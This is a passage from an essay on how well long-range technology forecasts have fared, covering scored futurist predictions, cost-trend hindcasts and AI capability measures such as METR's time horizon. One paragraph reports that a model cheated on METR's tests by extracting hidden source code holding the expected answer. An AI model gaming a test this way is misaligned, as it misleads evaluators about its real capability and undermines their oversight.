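Someone who knew nothing about technology and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Ordinary people do better than this on general-knowledge questions. In research Muehlhauser cites, untrained people who said they were 90% sure were right 70–80% of the time.

Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, because many of the forecasts are so radical that it is hard to imagine anyone being nearly certain of them. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90–95% of the innovations had a "great likelihood", which may have meant something like 65–90%. But even if they thought only 90 of the 100 innovations had a great likelihood, and put each of those at 65%, they should have expected about 58 to come true. The judges accepted only about 45 of all 100.

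He ultimately prefers the harsher reading because Kahn and Wiener added a second list of 25 possibilities they considered "less likely". They described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the first list's 100 items must have had a chance above 83%.

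This relies heavily on a loose phrase about betting. The authors may only have meant that the second list was less likely on the whole, and they also wrote that their book didn't try to predict any particular aspect of the future. They were overconfident on either reading, but it's unclear by how much.

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, distinguishes overconfidence from a lack of foresight. He thinks that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish only because they sounded certain. The distinction is sound, but a hit rate near half is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Writers who want to be interesting avoid both obvious and absurd predictions, and the remaining ones might come true about half the time no matter who makes them.

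### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Karnofsky commissioned a new collection from Arb Research, a small consultancy. He wanted forecasters who had thought about technologies somewhat like AI but hadn't become famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb used only their nonfiction.

Arb searched 475 files, about a third of everything the three had published outside fiction, and contractors helped score the hundreds of predictions it found. Most of the predictions had no clear date. For those, Arb generally assumed the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also offered readers $5 for every entry it changed because of their criticism.

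These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky excludes ambiguous cases and near misses from his hit rate. The last column shows the rate if they all count as wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving those out | Hit rate, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
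| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's correct predictions are the most impressive. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be working on a manned expedition, and that people would also use telephone screens to study documents and photographs. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein correctly predicted that there would be no time travel, but he got only 1 right out of the 17 predictions that the scorers rated as difficult and could judge right or wrong.

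Arb also recorded whether each prediction was only about what a technology could do, or about how it would interact with the economy or culture, which lets us check Wise's finding on a separate set of forecasts. For the three writers together, 110 of the 216 settled predictions about capability were right (51%), compared with 61 of the other 173 (35%). Each writer did better on capability, by 73% to 32% for Asimov, 51% to 40% for Clarke and 41% to 19% for Heinlein. Clarke supplied most of the predictions and many of them overlap, so the exact size of the gap means little. But two collections, made almost fifty years apart and drawn from different forecasters, both show that people predict machines better than their effects on society.

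### "Fine" or poor

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) summarizes Arb's report as finding that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky calls the record "fine" and treats it as one reason to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. He admits that "fine" has no clear benchmark and that others could look at the same predictions and disagree.

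The software engineer Dan Luu disagrees. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their concrete predictions as written. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller and Gerard O'Neill had made few predictions he could check yet, and he found none of those correct. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were mostly too vague to score.

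Luu has four main objections to the way Arb and Karnofsky arrived at much higher figures:

- Karnofsky drops near misses from the count, although a near miss is still a miss.
- Arb marked some statements as right that nothing could have proved wrong. One said that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, and another was a string of questions about computers in professional sport.
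- Other successes only said that a trend already under way would continue, such as pollution becoming more apparent.
- Most of the predictions are vague, as Arb itself says, so their hit rate isn't comparable with that of precise forecasts.

The first objection makes the least difference. The last column of the table is stricter than Luu asks for, since it counts even the truly ambiguous cases as wrong, yet the hit rates fall by only 3 to 9 points. Luu accepts that the three writers still score well above his futurists after this correction.

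The objection to unfalsifiable statements could matter more, but to explain the gap it would have to apply to most of the successes. A critic would have to strike out about 112 of Clarke's 129 successes to bring his rate down to Dixon's 10%. Luu quotes only a few examples, which show that Arb's figures are too high but not that they are too high by nearly that much. Much of the difference probably comes from the people scored. Luu's futurists sold bold visions for a living, and several of them assumed that every exponential trend would continue.

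Luu also looked for people who had predicted well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's internal memos of the 1990s correctly described how the web browser could become more important than Windows. Luu concludes from such cases that good predictors know their subject deeply, whereas Wise found that expertise in the field didn't help.

Wise's evidence is better on this point. Luu picked his successful predictors from memory after everyone on the Wikipedia list had done badly, and he warns that this could bias the result. Yegge was mostly looking 5 to 10 years ahead, which is easier than 30. Steve Ballmer also had deep knowledge, but while running Microsoft he wrongly said that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Luu's most accurate predictor, the economist Bryan Caplan, won 23 bets out of 23, largely by taking the safe side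 against people with extreme opinions. That takes good judgment, but it would rarely help anyone foresee a big change.

### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil is an inventor who expects technological progress to keep accelerating. More people have scored his forecasts than those of any other living futurist, and their results differ widely.

| Who scored | Which predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
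| Kurzweil | 147, by his own count | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| A second group, 2013 | The same book's predictions about 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list | 7% |

Kurzweil's admirers repeat the 86% figure, which includes 115 predictions he considered correct and 12 he called "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, the score he gave himself would fall to 78%.

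Stuart Armstrong, who organised both volunteer assessments, used predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Assessing Kurzweil* he concludes that Kurzweil can't claim more than 50% accuracy for his 2009 predictions, but thinks that even 30% is much better than chance for statements this specific. Nobody knows what score chance would produce, though, and one of the volunteers explained in the comments that the way predictions are counted can change the score. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated this as two predictions, and the volunteer marked the first false and the second, which required no foresight, true. That gave a score of 50%, whereas a single combined prediction would have been a miss.

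Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the assessors called 12% of the 2019 predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide on 10%. His predictions about virtual reality particularly hurt his score. He expected ordinary phone calls to include three-dimensional images so realistic that people would believe the caller was in the room.

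Luu points out that these percentages are shares of all the marks, not of the predictions. When he averaged the marks for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle, because one or two dissenting volunteers are enough to move a prediction out of the top category. It also lowered the share rated "false", to 32 of the 105 predictions (30%), compared with 52% of the marks. Luu's 3% is therefore too low, and Albright's 45% may be too low for the same reason.

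Some of Kurzweil's misses were timing errors. He expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong in his 2022 scores and thought that even the versions available then worked poorly. Phone makers have since built live call translation into ordinary handsets, so Kurzweil was right about the technology and about twenty years early. But his 2001 prediction that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year has still not come true.

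Luu also rejects the defence that Kurzweil's low score is respectable because his predictions were bold. His correct predictions were mostly cautious, such as the continued use of cochlear implants, so they do little to support his theory of accelerating progress.

### What the forecasters left out

*Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), a report by the US government's National Resources Committee, is one of the best sets of forecasts to check for omissions. The sociologist William Ogburn led the work, and the report named thirteen inventions that might soon have large social effects: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the car trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that could take off steeply, and "tray agriculture"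 (growing crops in trays of liquid nutrients).

By a fairly generous count, eight of the thirteen on the list came into wide use: the cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, cellulose fibres, synthetic rubber, television and the fax. That 62% hit rate is higher than for Kahn and Wiener or any of the three novelists.

But critics usually name five developments that the report missed: nuclear energy, radar, the jet engine, antibiotics and the electronic computer. All five were in use within ten years, and they probably mattered at least as much as the cotton picker and the fax.

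These omissions don't lower the 62% hit rate, because it counts only the forecasts the committee made. Leaving out speculative forecasts can even raise it. Suppose the committee had added ten speculative forecasts and been right about two, radar and antibiotics. Its hit rate would have fallen from 8 in 13 to 10 in 23, or 43%, but the report would have been much more useful to anyone planning for the 1940s.

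The committee estimated that about 30 years passed on average between an invention's early origins and its social effects, which would give an attentive government plenty of warning. Early signs of antibiotics and jets did exist, since Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928 and Frank Whittle ran his first jet engine two months before the report appeared. But governments were keeping their work on radar secret. Nuclear fission was harder to foresee because no one discovered it until December 1938, less than seven years before the United States dropped two atomic bombs. The war shortened several of these intervals, and a government that relied on the 30-year average could still be surprised by an invention that took effect much sooner.

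In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke drew up a table of expected and unexpected inventions and discoveries. The expected column includes cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships, telephones and robots, as well as immortality, invisibility and telepathy. The unexpected column includes X-rays, nuclear energy, radio and television, photography, sound recording, quantum mechanics and the transistor. As far as Clarke knew, nobody had foreseen anything in the unexpected column very far in advance.

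The expected things are mostly old wishes, such as flying or talking to someone far away. People could imagine them without knowing the science, which is why many of them may be impossible. Most of the unexpected things depended on discoveries about nature that nobody had been looking for.

Clarke's claim is too strong, though. Tiphaigne de la Roche's 1760 French novel *Giphantie* describes a coated canvas that captures and keeps an image, decades before photography was invented. In 1878 the cartoonist George du Maurier drew parents in London using a screen above the fireplace to talk to their daughter overseas. H. G. Wells, who had doubted that aircraft would matter much, wrote about atomic bombs in 1914. None of them knew how the devices they described would work, but neither did most people who predicted flying machines.

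Neither column of Clarke's table includes vaccines, anaesthetics, antibiotics or the contraceptive pill, and the computer appears only if "electronics" or "robots" covers it. Clarke knew physics and space travel best, and the surprises he listed came from those fields. A doctor writing in 1962 would have drawn up a different table, and a historian of women's work would probably have listed the pill first.

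### Why these studies teach less than they might

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the existing collections and a new one he had commissioned, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them. One reason is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how often a forecast has to be right to be reliable. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet met that description depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

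Precise forecasts are easier to check, but true-or-false scoring can be unfair to them. Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people that year. The actual figures were about 370 parts per million and 6.1 billion. True-or-false scoring would count both forecasts as wrong, though they were close enough to be useful. It would count a vaguer forecast, that both numbers would rise a lot, as correct.

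Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Kahn and Wiener were unusual in giving even an ambiguous figure, and nobody can calculate calibration for most of the others. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to go back and check. If they had known that someone would score their predictions, they might have made fewer and better ones.

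The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked ordinary engineers which of the 100 innovations they expected, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse than Kahn and Wiener's 45%. Karnofsky mentions two other studies, with accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and says the numbers are difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the predictions were.

Arb tried to fill this gap by having its scorers rate each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend suggested it). But the scorers knew how things had turned out, and events often look obvious afterwards. Clarke was right more often about his difficult predictions (58%) than about his predictions overall (47%), the opposite of what we'd expect if the ratings measured difficulty well. Only 24 of the difficult predictions had a clear outcome, though, so the difference could be luck.

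Larger collections would help with that, but they take a lot of work, and Arb needed about eight weeks to cover three writers. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tested whether language models could do some of this work. OpenAI's GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, depending on the run, while o1, also from OpenAI, was more consistent. In a typical run, o1 found 15 predictions where Arb's human readers had found 14. Ten of these matched, and o1 gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb had.

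Agreement on seven out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Someone would still have to decide whether a near miss counts as a miss, and Spicer wasn't sure which scoring rules people would trust a model to apply.

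## Statistical tests of extrapolating trends

Price forecasts are easier to score than predictions about intelligent roads, because nobody has to decide what "wide access" means and the error is a number. Researchers have therefore run thousands of hindcasts on the costs of technologies. The results are good evidence that forecasters can predict one part of technological change, which is how a measure that someone has already chosen, such as the cost of a watt of solar capacity, will change.

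*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity whose costs behaved very differently. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. American nuclear power became two or three times more expensive after the first commercial plant opened in 1956, and for several decades experts' forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. The price of solar panels, in 2013 dollars, fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330.

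### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond work with the logarithm of cost, so that a fall from $100 to $90 counts the same as a fall from $10 to $9. Each year the log cost y changes by a fixed amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The shocks average zero, have a standard deviation of σ, and are permanent, so if panels become unexpectedly cheap one year, the next forecast starts from the new low price. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the log cost would instead expect the price to return to the line, which gives less accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

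To estimate the drift from the past m years, the forecaster subtracts the log cost m years ago from today's log cost and divides by m. The central forecast for τ years ahead is today's log cost plus τ times the estimated drift.

Two things can make this forecast wrong. New shocks accumulate, and each year of them adds σ² to the variance of the error, which makes τσ² in all. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because it is an average of m noisy changes and so has a variance of σ²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of τ. Adding the two gives:

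variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a technology has a drift of −0.10 a year, a fall in cost of about 9.5% a year, with σ = 0.15 and 20 years of data. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is e⁻¹, or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.3375, so the standard deviation is 0.58. One standard deviation either side of the centre gives a range from e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42), or about 21% to 66% of today's cost.

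Real shocks aren't independent, however. A year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to come before another such year. Farmer and Lafond's correlated version therefore lets 63% of each year's new shock carry over into the following year. Shocks then take longer to cancel out, so the central forecast stays the same but the range widens. These are the results for the same imaginary technology, as a share of today's cost:

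| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range, basic model | Range, correlated model | Chance of costing more than today, correlated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 42–88% | 37–99% | 15% |
| 10 | 37% | 21–66% | 17–80% | 10% |
| 20 | 14% | 5–35% | 4–49% | 6% |

The technology has about a 26% chance of costing more next year than it does today. As the forecaster looks further ahead, the exact price becomes harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict whether the price will be lower than today's.

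### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they took every possible past year as a starting point, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in each later year with data. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Errors grew with time roughly as the formula implies, but the basic model was too confident, since the average squared error was about twice what it predicted. The correlated model matched the errors well, partly because Farmer and Lafond chose its carry-over of 63% to produce that match. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the price series, they got only about 25%, which fitted the errors less well. Still, a single number matched the errors across 20 different horizons, which is impressive. The forecasts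 showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, but few of the series are long enough to test this.

Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Transistors are a partial exception. Their log cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a year in which the price rose would have been very unusual. This may help explain why forecasters have done so well on computers.

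The 53 technologies aren't a fair sample of everything an inventor might propose. Farmer and Lafond's database classes 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes plastics and metals. Unlike the Aerocar, all of them stayed on sale long enough to leave a price record. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 others, including nuclear power, after looking at the technologies' full records, which a forecaster in the past wouldn't have had. The method can handle a cost that rises or stays flat, but these hindcasts don't test how well it does so.

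Their forecast for solar panels is a fairer test because they made it before the outcome was known. Using 33 years of prices, they estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their formula gives a central forecast for 2024 of about $0.27 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from $0.06 to $1.28. Chinese wholesale panels sold for around $0.10 per watt in late 2024, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That is far below the central forecast but inside the range. A range that wide is more useful for judging whether solar power will get cheaper at all than for deciding whether to build a panel factory.

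### Rival formulas and sudden gains

Extrapolating cost over time is a general form of Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who observed that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience instead. It holds that each doubling of the total units ever made cuts the cost by the same percentage. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2012) reports hindcasts of six such formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good.

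Wright's law and Moore's law performed so similarly because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and that total production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20% every two years, as it would under Moore's law. The two laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up. Under Wright's law, a government that places large orders for a new kind of battery will bring the price down sooner, but if cost depends only on time, the government would do better to wait. Nagy and colleagues' data contain too few sudden changes in production growth to show which law is right.

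Averages over decades can also hide uneven progress. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They tracked the level that the top 1% of each year's products reached on 29 measures of performance, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Of the streaks of years with such advances, 77.8% lasted only one year.

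They also found that in three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain on average. With steady progress, it would have supplied a third. Some of that difference comes from the method, because every window has to start with an advance but doesn't have to include another. But the short runs also suggest that progress was uneven.

This is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's results. A component that improves in three jumps of 60% over a decade ends up about four times better, an average of 15% a year. Someone who predicts 15% every year will get the decade's total improvement about right, despite being wrong in nearly every year.

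M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the next advance for 204 measures. One set of models used only the history of the best products. Another added twenty market indicators, including competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale. The indicators didn't improve the forecasts. The catalogues don't record sales or what buyers would have paid for a better part, so data on demand may still improve forecasts.

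### METR's time horizon

AI has no single price or speed to extrapolate, so researchers had to construct a measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's *time horizon*. A horizon of three hours means the model completes about half the tasks that take a person three hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

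*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These horizons doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. METR's own estimates also vary by period. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

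The forecast depends heavily on which doubling time is used. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every three months leads to about 3,100 hours two years later, or a year and a half of full-time work. A doubling every seven months leads to about 130 hours, or just over three weeks. In Farmer and Lafond's terms, this is uncertainty about the drift, which matters most when the data cover few years. A forecaster who uses only recent models may catch a real acceleration, but has less data to distinguish it from noise.

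The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a gap of almost four doublings, which is nearly a year of progress at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower rate.

Since then, models have become too capable for the test to measure reliably. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) describes the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. METR considers none of those estimates reliable.

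METR has begun to use other measures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model, and they scored between $0 and $3,300. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that progress was still fast and getting harder to measure. Any measure that replaces the time horizon will start with a short record, so its drift will be poorly known.

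### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI deals differently with tests that become too easy. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) by jointly estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Exam boards use a similar method to compare students who sat different papers. A harder benchmark can extend the scale as long as some models have been tested on both the new benchmark and the old ones.

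Epoch's index has been steadier. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Mythos Preview caused alarm when it reached the top of METR's chart, but Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off the trend on Epoch's index.

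Evidence from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes it harder to conclude that progress has stayed on trend. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark index Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that progress had been about twice as fast, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

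Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development), the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks that reading fails when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

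A single jump and a lasting acceleration can look nearly the same after one year but lead to very different forecasts for the next five. M'Hamdi and Jeong's components show that single jumps are common, at least in electronics. METR's access to unreleased models is a good reason to take the acceleration seriously, but I would not call it an established trend.

### From scores and prices to uses

Progress on a test doesn't translate directly into progress at work. METR's tasks can be scored automatically by a computer, and Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that few of them punish mistakes or require the model to work with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own researchers' tasks. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of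 four to eight hours.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time at two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of a few hours at most, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated benchmark curves greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is right that the curves overstate practical ability, but it is less clear that the gap is widening, because agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the practical horizon more than doubled in seven months.

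The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A forecaster who knew only the average couldn't have predicted which kind of work would change first.

Forecasters can't use the trend on one benchmark to predict progress on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013. That person might have predicted the 2015 scores, but had no way to know that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

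Adoption is hard to extrapolate even when a technology's purpose is clear. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate, though they warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of energy use. Solar power spread more slowly than the trend implied even though panels became cheaper than Farmer and Lafond's central forecast. The International Energy Agency's scenario at the time of their forecast, 16% of electricity by 2050, now looks too cautious.

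If somebody has already thought of a use for a technology, a cost curve can help predict when it will become affordable and so prevent timing errors. Suppose a device needs $10,000 worth of transistors and would sell widely if they cost $100. At the rate in Farmer and Lafond's data, a fall of about 39% a year, transistors would take just over nine years to become that cheap.

In the 1965 article that led to his law, Moore mentioned home computers and personal portable communications equipment. He got those ideas by imagining what people might do with cheap circuits, since his graph showed only dates and numbers of components. A correct forecast of chip prices in 1975 would have shown that computers would become cheap enough for ordinary households. That forecast would not have shown that social media would emerge, because social media also depended on people wanting to share their lives with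 acquaintances and on advertisers paying to reach them.

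## Theories of why the direction of change is hard to foresee

Philosophers and economists have proposed several explanations of why people could foresee cheap computer chips but not social media. Some imply that no forecaster could have done better, while others imply only that most forecasters focus on the wrong things.

### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history. The proof is in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that social scientists can forecast history from its laws, much as astronomers forecast eclipses. It has three main steps:

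1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore no such method can predict the course of history.

Few people would deny the first step, so the argument depends on the second. Popper defends the second step by arguing that nobody can know today what they will only discover tomorrow. For example, a physicist who could work out next year's discovery in full today would already have made it.

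In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used a story set in the Old Stone Age to illustrate why inventions are hard to predict. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle. In doing so, the forecaster has invented the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict.

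Nuclear energy was one of the omissions from the 1937 report by Ogburn's committee, and it fits the argument well. To explain how a uranium bomb would work, a committee member would first have had to discover fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei.

Popper accepted forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out predicting history only as far as new knowledge affects it. A Mises Wire discussion of his argument mentions that Marx, one of Popper's targets, has been defended on similar grounds, as describing tendencies that other events could stop rather than a fixed future. A technology forecaster can also say that electric cars will spread if batteries become cheap, but someone still has to judge how likely that is to happen to batteries.

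A more serious objection is that people can often foresee that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA didn't decide how to do it until July 1962, when it chose to send a small craft down from a ship in lunar orbit. The landing took place five months before the deadline.

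The physicist Leo Szilard came closer to describing the missing knowledge itself. In 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction and release a huge amount of energy. When he applied for a patent the next year, he knew what the element had to do but not which element would do it.

Forecasts that set a date for a technical goal fail when too much of the necessary knowledge or technology is missing. In 1970 the US Congress resolved that cancer should be conquered by 1976, but biologists didn't yet know which genes make a normal cell cancerous. When Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, engineers already understood the physics of spaceflight and had rockets that could reach orbit.

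MacIntyre's story about the wheel also makes prediction look harder than it usually is, because coming up with the idea of a wheel is most of the work of inventing one. The idea was the easy part of inventing the mobile phone, so Tesla could describe one in 1926 without inventing it.

Popper's second step is therefore right about the content of a discovery, but people can sometimes predict whether a discovery will come and roughly when. Farmer and Lafond forecast cheaper solar panels without knowing what the engineers would change. Their method could not have predicted X-rays, which nobody had set out to find.

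### Inventions made for one purpose and used for another

Popper's argument no longer applies once an invention exists, but its uses are still hard to foresee. The economist Nathan Rosenberg gives the laser as an example in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). Charles Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize for the research behind the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs at first refused to patent it because light waves had never mattered in communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. By the early 1990s, companies were installing fibre optic cables that used laser light and could carry nearly 1.5 million.

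The lawyers were right about the glass that existed at the time. Light in the optical fibre of the early 1960s lost about 1,000 decibels per kilometre. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold loss, so only 1% of the light was left after 20 metres. In 1970 the glassmaker Corning produced a fibre that lost less than 20 decibels per kilometre, which left 1% after a full kilometre. Modern fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, so the light travels 100 kilometres before it is that faint. To see the laser's value to a telephone company, the lawyers would have had to foresee glass that lost a fiftieth as many decibels per kilometre as the glass of their day.

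Rosenberg thinks the direction of change is typically hard to foresee because new technologies arrive in a primitive state and their uses depend on later improvements. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that gas turbines were impractical for aircraft because they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

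Inventors also tend to start with a narrow problem, which gives them little reason to think about other uses. Eighteenth-century British engineers built steam engines to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded the engine only as a pump. Later improvements made it useful in textile mills and ironworks. In the United States before the Civil War, its main use was transport, including steamboats.

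People also often see a new technology as a supplement to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders for the canals. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages where wires couldn't go, especially to ships. When somebody first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it: Sunday sermons.

Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal", and he deliberately chose important inventions. That choice probably exaggerates how often uses come as a surprise. An invention with many uses is more likely to become important, and also more likely to have a use that people failed to foresee. Historians have less reason to write about inventions that were used as expected, such as the washing machine.

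Some people foresaw uses that others missed. David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little formal education who later built up the broadcaster RCA, saw that radio could bring music and news into every home. Both American and Japanese developers of the video recorder knew that households might want one. According to Rosenberg, the crucial difference was that the Japanese firms were confident they could make it cheap and good enough.

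In that case the Americans misjudged the engineering more than they missed the use. So did Thomas Watson, president of IBM, who saw no large market for computers in the late 1940s. His view was reasonable if computers were going to stay like ENIAC, which filled a huge room and had 18,000 vacuum tubes. Forecasters can correct mistakes like Watson's with a good cost curve, but Marconi couldn't have got the idea of broadcasting from one.

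### How often drugs find unexpected uses

Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the term *exaptation* in 1982 for biological features that evolved for one function, or for none, and later served another. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly.

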